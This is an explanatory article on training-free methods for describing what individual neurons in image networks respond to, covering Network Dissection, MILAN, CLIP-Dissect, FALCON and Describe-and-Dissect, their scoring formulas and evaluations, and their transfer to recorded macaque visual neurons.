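# Training-free natural-language description of artificial neurons, and its transfer to biological neurons

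## Neurons, selectivity and what "training-free" means

Automated neuron description is a branch of interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network that classifies photographs contains thousands of internal quantities, called neurons, whose values change with the picture it receives. Some neurons track things people have words for, such as dogs, stripes or the colour red. Researchers want a program that can give each neuron a description, meaning a word, phrase or short text for the inputs that drive it. Early programs needed images that people had labelled for the purpose. Since 2022, many have relied on general-purpose models of images and language, and neuroscientists have begun to use the same procedure on recordings from living brains.

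### Neurons in networks and in brains

In a convolutional network, the older standard design for image recognition, each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per position, called its activation map. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, follow common usage and call each channel (a filter with its map) a neuron. They average the map over all positions to get a single number per image, the neuron's activation. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, write this as $a = p(f(x))$, where $f$ runs the image $x$ through the network up to the chosen layer, $p$ pools each map into one number, and the vector $a$ has one entry per neuron. The layers they study in newer vision transformers already output one number per neuron, so no pooling is needed. Because averaging discards spatial information, a neuron that is very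 active at one small spot can get the same activation as one that is faintly active everywhere. Oikarinen and Weng name this loss as the main limitation of their method.

A biological neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other cells. An experimenter shows an image repeatedly, because the number of spikes that follow usually varies, and takes the average count as the neuron's response. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings from macaque monkeys that held their gaze still while natural images appeared. The recorded neurons were in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, and V4, a middle stage. Functional MRI, the usual method in humans, is much coarser. It tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold very many neurons, so a description of a voxel describes those neurons as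 a group.

For all of these, a description should capture selectivity, meaning which inputs raise or lower the activity and by how much. Selectivity is a function from inputs to numbers. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, say a description should approximate this function in human-readable form, so that a reader can tell which inputs cause high activation and which do not. They also use "neuron" for any part of a network that outputs one number, including a weighted sum of several neurons.

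A formula can describe the preferred pattern of some cells in V1. A simple cell's pattern is close to a Gabor function, a small striped patch with a particular orientation, stripe width, phase, size and place in the visual field, and the cell fires faster the more closely a stimulus resembles it. No formula covers V4 cells as broadly. They respond to curvature, fragments of shape and patches of colour, according to the textbook account summarised in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026). Lad and colleagues propose using words instead of a formula.

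*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, by Franke and colleagues, reports that many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 have an elevated baseline firing rate, which one visual feature raises and a different feature lowers. This differs from the classic picture of a visual neuron as a detector that stays mostly silent until its preferred pattern appears. A phrase that names only the preferred feature of such a neuron omits the feature that lowers its firing rate.

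### The basic recipe

For example, a researcher might want to describe a neuron late in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. She runs 50,000 photographs, called the probing dataset, through the network and records the neuron's activation for each. She then looks at the 15 photographs with the highest activations, called the top-activating images. Nine show bicycles, four show horse carts, one shows a Ferris wheel, and one shows an umbrella from below, so she labels the neuron "wheels".

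"Wheels" describes 14 of the neuron's top 15 images, and "spokes spreading from a centre" describes all 15. If the neuron responds to wheels, its activation should be high for a tractor tyre with a solid hub and low for a spider's web. If it responds to spokes, the reverse should hold. The 15 images cannot show which description is right, because they are only 0.03 per cent of the probing dataset and include neither a tyre on its own nor a web. The rest of the dataset cannot show this either if it also lacks such pictures. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may also have only one of them in its top 15 images.

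Every method in this field follows some version of these steps, and the methods differ mostly in who or what looks at the images and proposes the words. At first, people did this themselves. Manual inspection gives good descriptions, but a single modern network has far too many neurons to inspect this way.

### Matching neurons to hand-drawn labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the first automatic method in *Network Dissection* and likened it to the way neuroscientists study biological neurons. They turned the task of saying what the images share into a matching problem. People had already outlined the concepts in a set of images, and the program looked for the concept whose outlines best matched each neuron's activity.

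The calculation uses the full activation map, before any averaging. For neuron $k$ the program finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$. For concept $c$, the human annotators' outlines give a second mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union of the two, summed over the dataset:

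$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the neuron is strongly active on exactly the pixels that show the concept. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept when the score passed 0.04, and gave it the best-scoring label. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8 per cent of their area. Changing the threshold changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked. A threshold of 0.04 is therefore good enough for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular label is right.

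One of their experiments bears on whether single neurons are worth describing. They replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of those neurons that carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 per cent. The learned neurons therefore match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

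Most of the work went into the labels. The dataset, Broden, merges five earlier collections, most of them labeled at the pixel level. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count 1,197 concepts in it in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) gives its size as over 60,000 images. To add a concept, someone has to outline it in new images. A 2020 version used a segmentation model to draw the outlines, but someone still had to train that model on pixel-level labels, and its vocabulary was also fixed.

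A neuron scores badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks, even if its behaviour is clear to a person. Among neurons that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first, where Broden had too few colours and textures. They accepted 91 and 82 per cent, respectively, of the labels written by people for the same layers. For one neuron, the annotators wrote "windows" and the program chose "chequered", and both labels fit the pictures.

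### Training a captioner for neurons

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues dropped the fixed list in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a method called MILAN. They represented each neuron by the 15 images that activated it most, marked the regions where it was most active, and paid online workers to write one sentence on what the marked regions had in common. Three workers described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks.

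On these 60,000 sentences they trained two models. One is a captioner, which estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person who saw the image set $E$ would write the description $d$. The other is a small language model that estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ about any neuron whatever. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

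$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The subtraction lowers the scores of generic captions. "Objects" may be a likely caption for these 15 images, but it is also likely for any other 15. At full weight, the second term also penalizes words like "the" and makes captions ungrammatical. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied the term by 0.2 and used the score only to re-rank candidates to which the captioner had already assigned a high probability.

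At eight cents and about 30 seconds a sentence, the workers' pay comes to roughly $4,800 for some 500 hours, which is not much for a research dataset. The bigger limitation is that a captioner trained on 20,000 neurons can describe little beyond the kinds of images those neurons responded to. MILAN described a neuron whose top images included brass instruments as "noodle dishes", one whose top images included sea life as "similar color patterns", and one active on crowds as "athletes". On held-out neurons, its descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while the workers' descriptions averaged 4.5 words and used 4,600.

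MILAN's descriptions agreed with the workers' at a BERTScore of 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks it had not trained on, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. BERTScore rates how close two texts are in meaning. But the workers agreed with one another only at 0.17 to 0.27, so their descriptions are an imprecise standard, because people who look at the same 15 images write different things about them.

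Hernandez and colleagues also tested MILAN's descriptions by deleting neurons from a classifier. They trained the classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random class names printed there. Accuracy was 58.8 per cent. MILAN's descriptions of 300 neurons mentioned text, words or letters, and deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Deleting neurons without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The "text" labels evidently captured something true about what those neurons did in the network, which agreement between captions could not have shown. Hernandez and colleagues still call the descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy".

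### Pretrained tools

Around the same time, general-purpose models became good enough to do the work of MILAN's own captioner. Later methods combine four kinds of these models.

CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well any phrase matches any picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to match each image with its text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

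A captioner writes a sentence about a single picture. A common choice is the model from *BLIP* (2022), pretrained on image-text pairs from the web with synthetic captions added and bad captions filtered out.

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, can read a stack of captions and write down what they have in common.

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, so a method can create test images for a description instead of searching for them. Stable Diffusion, the most widely used here, is based on *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which reduced the computation needed by generating images in a compressed space instead of directly in pixels.

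### What the term covers

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, call their method training-free because they train no new models. More precisely, a method is training-free if it describes neurons without adjusting any model's parameters. The tools it uses did require a great deal of training, all of it for other purposes.

By that definition, Network Dissection also qualifies because it trains nothing, and Bai and colleagues list it as training-free. The methods after 2022 differ from earlier ones in needing neither a captioner trained on neurons nor a dataset with the concepts marked in it. Training-free methods can still be tuned. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings of their scoring rule by how well it labelled the last layer of one network, where the class names supply the right answers. Lad and colleagues revised the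 wording of their prompt on a small set of V4 neurons before running it on the rest.

When a better captioner appears, a researcher can swap it into a training-free method the same day, whereas improving MILAN would take a new round of annotation. But because a training-free method relies on existing tools, it can describe only what they recognise. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method may not work on networks for specialised material such as astronomical images, because CLIP handles such material poorly.

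In a brain, the first step is the difficult one. A network can process a million pictures, while experiments on living neurons have traditionally used hundreds or thousands. Researchers therefore usually begin by fitting an encoding model, which learns from the recordings to predict how a neuron or voxel will respond to an image, including images the subject never saw. Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through models of this kind and kept the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron before applying the pretrained tools. For biological neurons, then, "training-free" applies only to the describing step, and errors in the encoding model can affect which images are chosen and therefore the description.

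A description of a neuron is a hypothesis about how it responds to images. For the imagined wheel neuron, anyone who has the network can test the description by inputting a picture of a spider's web and measuring the response. For a V4 cell, the recordings are noisy and cover only the images the monkey saw, so a fitted model has to predict the responses to all other images. Lad and colleagues tested their descriptions on that model, not on the animals. What must a description predict to count as correct, and is the standard different for a living cell?

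## CLIP-Dissect: choosing a label from a word list

Oikarinen and Weng released CLIP-Dissect in 2022 and published it in 2023. Users can add a concept by typing a new line in a text file, whereas Network Dissection required someone to outline the concept by hand in new images. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture, so any set of images can be used with any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words for most of their experiments.

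### The algorithm

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training has made the embeddings of a picture and its own caption similar. The program embeds all $N$ probing images and all $M$ words, then fills a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per word:

$$P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$$

Here $I_i$ is the embedding of image $x_i$, $T_m$ is the embedding of word $t_m$, and the dot is their inner product. The code that Oikarinen and Weng released scales every embedding to length 1, so each entry is a cosine similarity. The column for "wheel" contains CLIP's estimates of how well "wheel" fits each image.

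Next, the program runs the same images through the network under study and stores the activations of neuron $k$ in a vector $q_k$, one number per image. It then compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$ and labels the neuron with the word whose column matches best. $P$ does not depend on the neuron, so the program computes it once and reuses it for every neuron in the network.

The difficult part is defining "matches best". Oikarinen and Weng's best rule, soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), picked the right label for 77 per cent of neurons on a test with known answers, averaged over four probing datasets. The obvious measure, cosine similarity between $q_k$ and the column, managed 10 per cent. They think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

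Like MILAN's score, SoftWPMI takes how well a word fits this neuron's images and subtracts how well it fits any neuron's images, but CLIP-Dissect computes both terms from $P$:

$$\mathrm{score}(t_m, k) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + w_{ik}\,[\,p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\,]\big) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

Here $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ is the probability of word $t_m$ when CLIP has to choose one word from the list for image $x_i$. It comes from a softmax over row $i$ of the matrix:

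$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{n=1}^{M} e^{aP_{i,n}}}$$

The constant $a$, set to 10, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best-fitting words.

The weight $w_{ik}$ is the probability that image $x_i$ shows what neuron $k$ responds to. Oikarinen and Weng decrease it linearly with rank, from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for all others. The expression inside the logarithm is at least $1 - w_{ik}$, so one top image that does not fit a word cannot rule the word out.

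Finally, $p(t_m)$ measures how well the word suits neurons in general. Let $C$ be the set of neurons in the layer:

$$p(t_m) \approx \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 + w_{ij}\,[\,p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\,]\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, determines how heavily the score penalises generic words.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and the word list is "wheel", "dog" and "outdoors". The numbers in this table are invented. The middle columns are entries of $P$ and the last two are activations.

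| Image | wheel | dog | outdoors | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle in a park | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Cart on a road | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Terrier on a lawn | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Sheepdog on a hill | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Bowl of soup | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the bicycle, the exponentials in the softmax are $e^{2.8} \approx 16.4$, $e^{1.6} \approx 5.0$ and $e^{2.9} \approx 18.2$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.416 for "wheel", 0.125 for "dog" and 0.459 for "outdoors". The same steps for the cart give 0.357, 0.161 and 0.482.

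With so few images, we count only the top two for each neuron, with weights of 0.998 and 0.97. For neuron A and "wheel", the bicycle contributes $1 + 0.998 \times (0.416 - 1) = 0.417$. Multiplying this by the cart's contribution gives 0.157. The formula adds the logarithms of these contributions, which is equivalent to multiplying them.

| | wheel | dog | outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product for neuron A | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.229 |
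| Product for neuron B | 0.015 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
| Average, $p(t_m)$ | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.216 |
| Score for neuron A | 0.60 | −1.6 | 0.06 |

"Outdoors" fits neuron A's images best, with a product of 0.229, but it fits neuron B's images almost as well. Subtracting $\log p(t_m)$ removes nearly all of its score, so neuron A gets the label "wheel" instead.

The calculation doesn't use the bowl of soup, so the label would still be "wheel" even if the soup had activated neuron A at 3.0, almost as strongly as the cart. The full method likewise ignores every image below a neuron's top hundred. This makes the labels more accurate on the test above, but it also means that a high score is no evidence about what doesn't activate the neuron.

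### Tests on neurons with a known answer

In the last layer of a classifier, each neuron stands for one class, so the class name is the correct label. Oikarinen and Weng used this to test CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. With the 1,000 class names as the word list and ImageNet's validation images as the probing dataset, it chose the right name for 95 per cent of the neurons. This is a favourable case, because they had tuned the scoring rule on last-layer neurons and the right name was always on the list.

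For word lists that might lack the class name, the CLIP-Dissect paper measured the cosine similarity between language-model embeddings of the label and the true name, where 1 means the same. The average was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 common words, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN.

A second test used ResNet-18, a smaller network, trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Of its 365 class names, 267 appear in Broden, the annotated dataset behind Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 58 per cent of the neurons for these classes and Network Dissection 44 per cent, although only Network Dissection had the human annotations. This comparison is more convincing than the first because both methods used the same images and words, taken from Broden.

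CLIP-Dissect can also name things that none of the probing images show. CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, contains no dogs or birds. Oikarinen and Weng used it as the probing dataset, and CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It labelled two heron neurons correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which a person would not have captioned "heron". Presumably both the network and CLIP represent these pictures as slightly similar to herons.

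CLIP-Dissect was reported to be 10 to 200 times faster than earlier methods, based on the time taken to label all neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 on one graphics processor. CLIP-Dissect took 3 minutes 50 seconds, MILAN took 55 minutes 30 seconds, and Network Dissection took more than four hours. *Compositional Explanations*, a 2020 extension of Network Dissection that searches for logical combinations of concepts, took well over 14 hours. All of these comparisons are with methods available in 2022, and newer methods, including LINE, have since scored higher. Researchers still use CLIP-Dissect, however. For example, *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies the original code to vision transformers with only minor changes.

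### Tests on hidden neurons

Neurons in earlier layers have no official names, so the evidence for them is weaker. Two evaluators looked at the ten images that most activated each of 500 random neurons and judged whether the neuron's label matched. If "maybe" counts as half a match, the labels matched 65.5 per cent of the time. The average match rate was about 81 per cent in the first layer of both networks and as low as 41 per cent in one middle layer.

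In a larger study, online workers rated their agreement with the labels from 1 to 5. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57, and words drawn at random from the list averaged 2.61. A random word should score close to 1, so the workers' ratings are noisy. The difference of about one point between the two averages is therefore more informative than the 3.57 alone.

Both studies used only the top ten images. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely for the neurons with the highest scores, the labels tended to fit images from the top 0.1 per cent of activations. In the top 1 and 5 per cent, many images showed things only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours fit these wider samples better than labels for objects did. One reason is that a probing dataset contains few pictures of any given object, so the wider samples for a neuron that detects that object include pictures of other things.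 But the result also means that a label can fit a neuron's top ten images well and the next thousand poorly.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested the labels without relying on human judgement. For each image, they found the neuron in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's prediction, and guessed the image's class from that neuron's label alone. They were right for 10.3 per cent of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4 per cent with Network Dissection's and 2.3 per cent with MILAN's. They did not expect high accuracy, because the most influential neuron often represents something other than the class itself.

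### What a word list leaves out

For last-layer neurons, the accuracy of the label depends heavily on the word list. With the same neurons, images and scoring rule, the average similarity to the true name was 0.97 when the list held the class names and 0.53 when it held 20,000 common words. A list of 3,000 words gave only 0.42, so a bigger list helps, but a list of single words can't include "sea lion". For a hidden neuron, nobody knows in advance which words to include. Zaigrajew and colleagues started their search from the 1,000 ImageNet class names and found that a label proposed by a language model beat those names for 25 per cent of neurons on average.

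The problem is worse in specialised fields. *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a medical counterpart of CLIP, avoids matching against a vocabulary because a robust medical word list is hard to build. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) keeps the original algorithm and SoftWPMI but replaces CLIP with a model for mammograms and uses a list of mammography concepts. The specialised model helps with CLIP's poor coverage of mammography, but someone still has to choose the concepts.

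CLIP-Dissect also returns a word even when none fits. It labelled one neuron in an early layer "music", although neither MILAN nor human annotators could find a clear concept for that neuron. A low score is some evidence that the label doesn't fit. Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating a neuron as uninterpretable if its best score is 0.16 or less, which would exclude 22 per cent of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 30 per cent in ResNet-18.

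Even a complete dictionary would have no label for "spokes spreading from a centre", because a single word cannot describe how several features combine. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairing the 100 best words for each neuron and scoring the pairs. They call the results promising but say the search needs to take less computation and become more consistent. Pairs would not help with another limitation they name, which is that a neuron may do different things at different levels of activation.

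Other errors come from CLIP. It tends to recognise objects, so a neuron that probably detects stripes got the label "zebra", and one that probably detects blue got "underwater". Human annotators made the second mistake too. In both cases, the label names something that often appears with the feature the neuron probably detects, and the top images alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

The activation map could sometimes separate them, but CLIP-Dissect averages the map and gives CLIP the whole image. One neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 responded to white backgrounds, and CLIP-Dissect missed this.

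### FALCON

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* to address both the loss of position and the confusion between things that appear together. FALCON crops each strongly activating image to the region that matters most for the neuron, which it finds with a gradient-based technique called GradCAM. CLIP then matches each crop to the five closest captions in LAION-400m, a very large collection of captioned images. FALCON takes its vocabulary from these captions and ranks the words by how well their captions match the crops, averaged over all the images.

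FALCON then searches the probing dataset for counterexamples, which are images that the rest of the network represents similarly to the neuron's top-activating images but that leave this neuron below its average activation. It discards any word that also describes these counterexamples. For one neuron, the top-ranked words were "white" and "dog". Images of other white dogs did not strongly activate the neuron, so FALCON dropped both words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "corded" and "komondor", a dog breed with a long corded coat.

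This makes some use of the images that CLIP-Dissect ignores. It could help to choose between "wheels" and "spokes" if the probing dataset contains a picture of something with spokes but no wheel, such as a spider's web.

Kalibhat and colleagues asked online workers to choose the best description for each of 115 neurons, but did not include CLIP-Dissect's descriptions among the choices. The workers chose FALCON's words 86 per cent of the time, MILAN's 13 per cent and Network Dissection's almost never. The question favoured FALCON because the workers had to judge which words fitted the strongly activating images and not the weakly activating ones, which is how FALCON selects its words.

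FALCON also leaves most neurons undescribed. It needs more than ten strongly activating images, and only about 20 per cent of the neurons in the final layers that Kalibhat and colleagues studied had that many. Some of these still responded to a mixture, such as mushrooms and water towers. Images that strongly activated two neurons had more in common, so FALCON can also describe pairs and larger groups. In *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron descriptions, FALCON could be applied only to layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18. Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that cropping is a good idea, because a crop can be too small to recognise. FALCON also returns a set of unconnected words, so the reader has to work out that "corded" describes the coat.

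## Describe-and-Dissect: writing a description from captions

Bai and colleagues wanted to describe neurons that no single word fits, which are common in the middle layers of a network. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), writes short phrases such as "colorful festive settings" instead of picking words from a list. A captioning model describes each top-activating image, a language model uses the captions to propose descriptions of the neuron, and a text-to-image model generates pictures to test the proposals on the neuron. Lad and colleagues later applied the same steps to macaque neurons.

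### Cropping the images

In most experiments, the probing dataset is Broden plus ImageNet's validation images. DnD takes the images with the highest activations and extracts the regions where the neuron was most active, which recovers some of the spatial information that CLIP-Dissect discards.

To find these regions, DnD applies Otsu's method, a 1979 technique for separating foreground from background, to the neuron's activation map. A threshold $\lambda$ splits the map into positions above it and positions below it. Otsu's method chooses the $\lambda$ that maximises

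$$\sigma_B^2 = W_b W_f (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

Here $W_f$ and $W_b$ are the fractions of positions above and below the threshold, and $\mu_f$ and $\mu_b$ are their mean activations. The product is large when both groups are sizeable and their means are far apart. DnD draws a box around each region above the threshold and crops the largest boxes, skipping any that overlap too much with an earlier crop.

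DnD adds the crops to the probing dataset, then selects the neuron's top-activating images from the combined set, so the selection can include both crops and whole images. Bai and colleagues keep the whole images because a crop can be too small to interpret. For one neuron in the third of ResNet-50's four main blocks of layers, the crops were so tight that the captioner was likely to misread them, and only the whole images made it clear that the neuron responded to dogs.

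Their other example is less convincing. The crops for a neuron in the first block showed only the colour blue, while the whole images suggested "aquatic", which they count as an improvement. But neurons this early mostly respond to simple features, so "blue" may well be the better description. CLIP-Dissect probably made the same mistake when it labelled a blue-detecting neuron "underwater". Zaigrajew and colleagues distrust cropping in general and blame it for DnD's low scores in their 2026 comparison.

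### From captions to candidates

BLIP writes a caption for each selected image. GPT-3.5 Turbo then shortens each caption, because BLIP's captions tend to include irrelevant details and are sometimes repetitive. In a second step, it looks for what the shortened captions have in common and writes a label of one to five words. The prompt for this step includes an instruction to cover "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities and two human-written examples. In one example, the captions mention a red tractor, a red dress and a red Chevrolet, and the answer is "red-themed scenes". DnD normally generates five candidate descriptions per neuron.

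The summary matters because each caption describes only one image. Without it, DnD described one neuron as "pile of oranges", which fitted a single image, although the images had the colour orange in common.

GPT-3.5 Turbo receives only the captions, so it can't identify a pattern that BLIP's captions leave out. For this reason, Bai and colleagues expect DnD to miss purely visual properties, such as contrast or the position of things in the image. They also show several failures. The top images of one neuron had animal ears in common, but the description left out the ears and wrongly added that the animals were resting. Another neuron apparently responded to patterns of lines, which DnD missed because the lines were part of natural scenes. When the images had no clear theme, DnD gave vague labels like "patterned items".

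The evidence that a better captioner helps is mixed. BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, led to similar descriptions overall but missed some simple features that BLIP had caught. GPT-4o, which can process images directly, often did about as well as BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo used together, and sometimes did worse.

Changing the language model seemed to make more difference. On 26 neurons in the last layer of ResNet-50, the average similarity between the description and the true class name rose from 0.14 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.45 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.47 with LLaMA2. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.46 over all 1,000 neurons in that layer. Evidently, either the 26 neurons were a poor sample or something went wrong in that run, so the gain may not hold for other neurons.

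### Testing the candidates on generated images

The five candidates all come from the same top-activating images, so they can all contain the same error. For example, the captions alone would not be enough to choose between "wheels" and "spokes". DnD therefore uses Stable Diffusion to generate ten new images for each candidate, runs all 50 through the network and ranks them by the neuron's activation, with rank 1 the highest.

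A candidate does well if its images rank near the top. To keep a few failed images from deciding the result, DnD uses only the five best ranks of each candidate. For candidate $j$, with ranks $H_{j,1}$ to $H_{j,5}$, it calculates the mean of the squares:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} H_{j,i}^2$$

Lower is better. DnD then puts the $N$ candidates in order of $s_j$, and the place of candidate $j$ in this order is $r_j$, with 1 for the best. The final score is

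$$\mathrm{score}_j = (N - r_j)\cdot c_j$$

where $c_j$ measures how much the generated images resemble the neuron's original top-activating images. It is the average cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings over all pairs of one generated and one original image. DnD gives the neuron the description with the highest score.

This example uses the wheel neuron introduced at the start, but with three candidates instead of five, so there are 30 generated images. All the ranks and similarities in this table are invented.

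| Candidate | Best five ranks | $s_j$ | $r_j$ | $c_j$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | 1, 2, 3, 9, 13 | 52.8 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 × 0.71 = 0.71 |
| spokes spreading from a centre | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 38.0 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 |
| outdoor vehicles | 10, 11, 12, 16, 19 | 196.4 | 3 | 0.68 | 0 × 0.68 = 0 |

"Wheels" has the three highest-ranking images, and a plain average of its five ranks would put it first, at 5.6 against 6.0 for "spokes". Squaring the ranks increases the penalty for its images at ranks 9 and 13, so "spokes" comes first. The images for "wheels" look more like the originals, but not by enough to change the result. With five candidates, the multipliers are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the runner-up can win only if its similarity is more than a third higher than the leader's, and the last candidate always scores zero.

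The ranks only compare the candidates with one another, so one of them wins even if all five are wrong. An easy way to catch this would be to check whether the winner's images activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do, but DnD does not do this.

The generated images are also likely to be typical examples of their prompts. Most of the wheels Stable Diffusion generates will probably have spokes, and many of the spokes will probably belong to wheels. DnD has no step for generating exceptions, such as a solid wheel or a spider's web.

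Another worry is that generated images may look unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Bai and colleagues reply that a description should hold for all inputs. If a neuron responds to only some kinds of car, "car" is too broad a description. This standard is demanding and good, but it assumes that the picture shows what the prompt asked for. A neuron may also respond weakly to a generated car because the picture is poor.

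DnD takes about 39 seconds per neuron on one graphics processor, or about 22 hours for a layer of 2,048 neurons, while CLIP-Dissect takes only minutes. Users can skip the image-generation step to save computation.

### What human raters preferred

The main evidence for DnD is a study with online workers. Bai and colleagues chose 200 random neurons from each of four layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 50 from each of four layers of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Three workers assessed each neuron. They saw its ten top-activating images and four descriptions, one from each method, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each description fitted most of the images. They also chose the best description.

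| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |

These figures exclude about a quarter of the responses, in which workers chose as best a description they had not rated highest. That left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18. The inconsistency suggests that many workers were not paying close attention, but DnD's lead is too large for inattention to explain.

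The choice of images probably helped DnD somewhat. The workers saw the images DnD had selected, which were those with the highest activation averaged over all positions. MILAN uses the images with the highest activation at any single position and describes only the active regions, but the workers saw images without those regions marked. A good MILAN description may therefore have looked wrong to them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of images would suit every method, and advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

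A more basic problem, as in the studies of CLIP-Dissect's labels, is that the workers saw only top-activating images. The study shows that DnD summarises a neuron's top images better than the other three methods, and in a form people like. It can't show whether the neuron responds to everything the description fits, or what happens at lower activations.

Three of DnD's five developers later made this criticism. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that such ratings measure only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the description covers. For *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), they had workers judge images from the full range of activations, and DnD scored below CLIP-Dissect on average.

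The same problem affects the evidence for the image-generation step. Bai and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used the first candidate, on 50 neurons from each of ResNet-50's four blocks. The step raised the mean rating from 3.84 to 3.97. Both versions scored 3.54 in the first block, and the largest gain was 0.24, in the third. For one neuron, the step replaced "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings".

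This gain of 0.13 is small compared with DnD's lead of 0.48 over CLIP-Dissect, so most of the lead seems to come from the captions and their summary. But the step is meant to catch descriptions that fit the top images by coincidence. If these raters also judged the descriptions by the top images alone, they couldn't tell when the step had succeeded, and they might even have preferred the coincidental description. The true benefit could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.13.

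For similar reasons, we can conclude little from the finding that the exact scoring formula hardly affects ratings. Volunteers gave an average rating of 3.95 to the descriptions chosen by a plain average of all ten ranks, 3.91 to those chosen by squared ranks, and 3.93 to those chosen by the full formula.

### Comparing descriptions with known answers

Bai and colleagues also compared DnD's descriptions with the class names for all 1,000 neurons in the last layer of ResNet-50, using three measures of text similarity. DnD scored higher than MILAN on all three. The difference was largest with MPNet, a language model that turns sentences into embeddings, where DnD scored 0.46 and MILAN scored 0.28. With CLIP's text encoder, the scores were 0.76 for DnD and 0.71 for MILAN, and with BERTScore they were 0.829 and 0.821.

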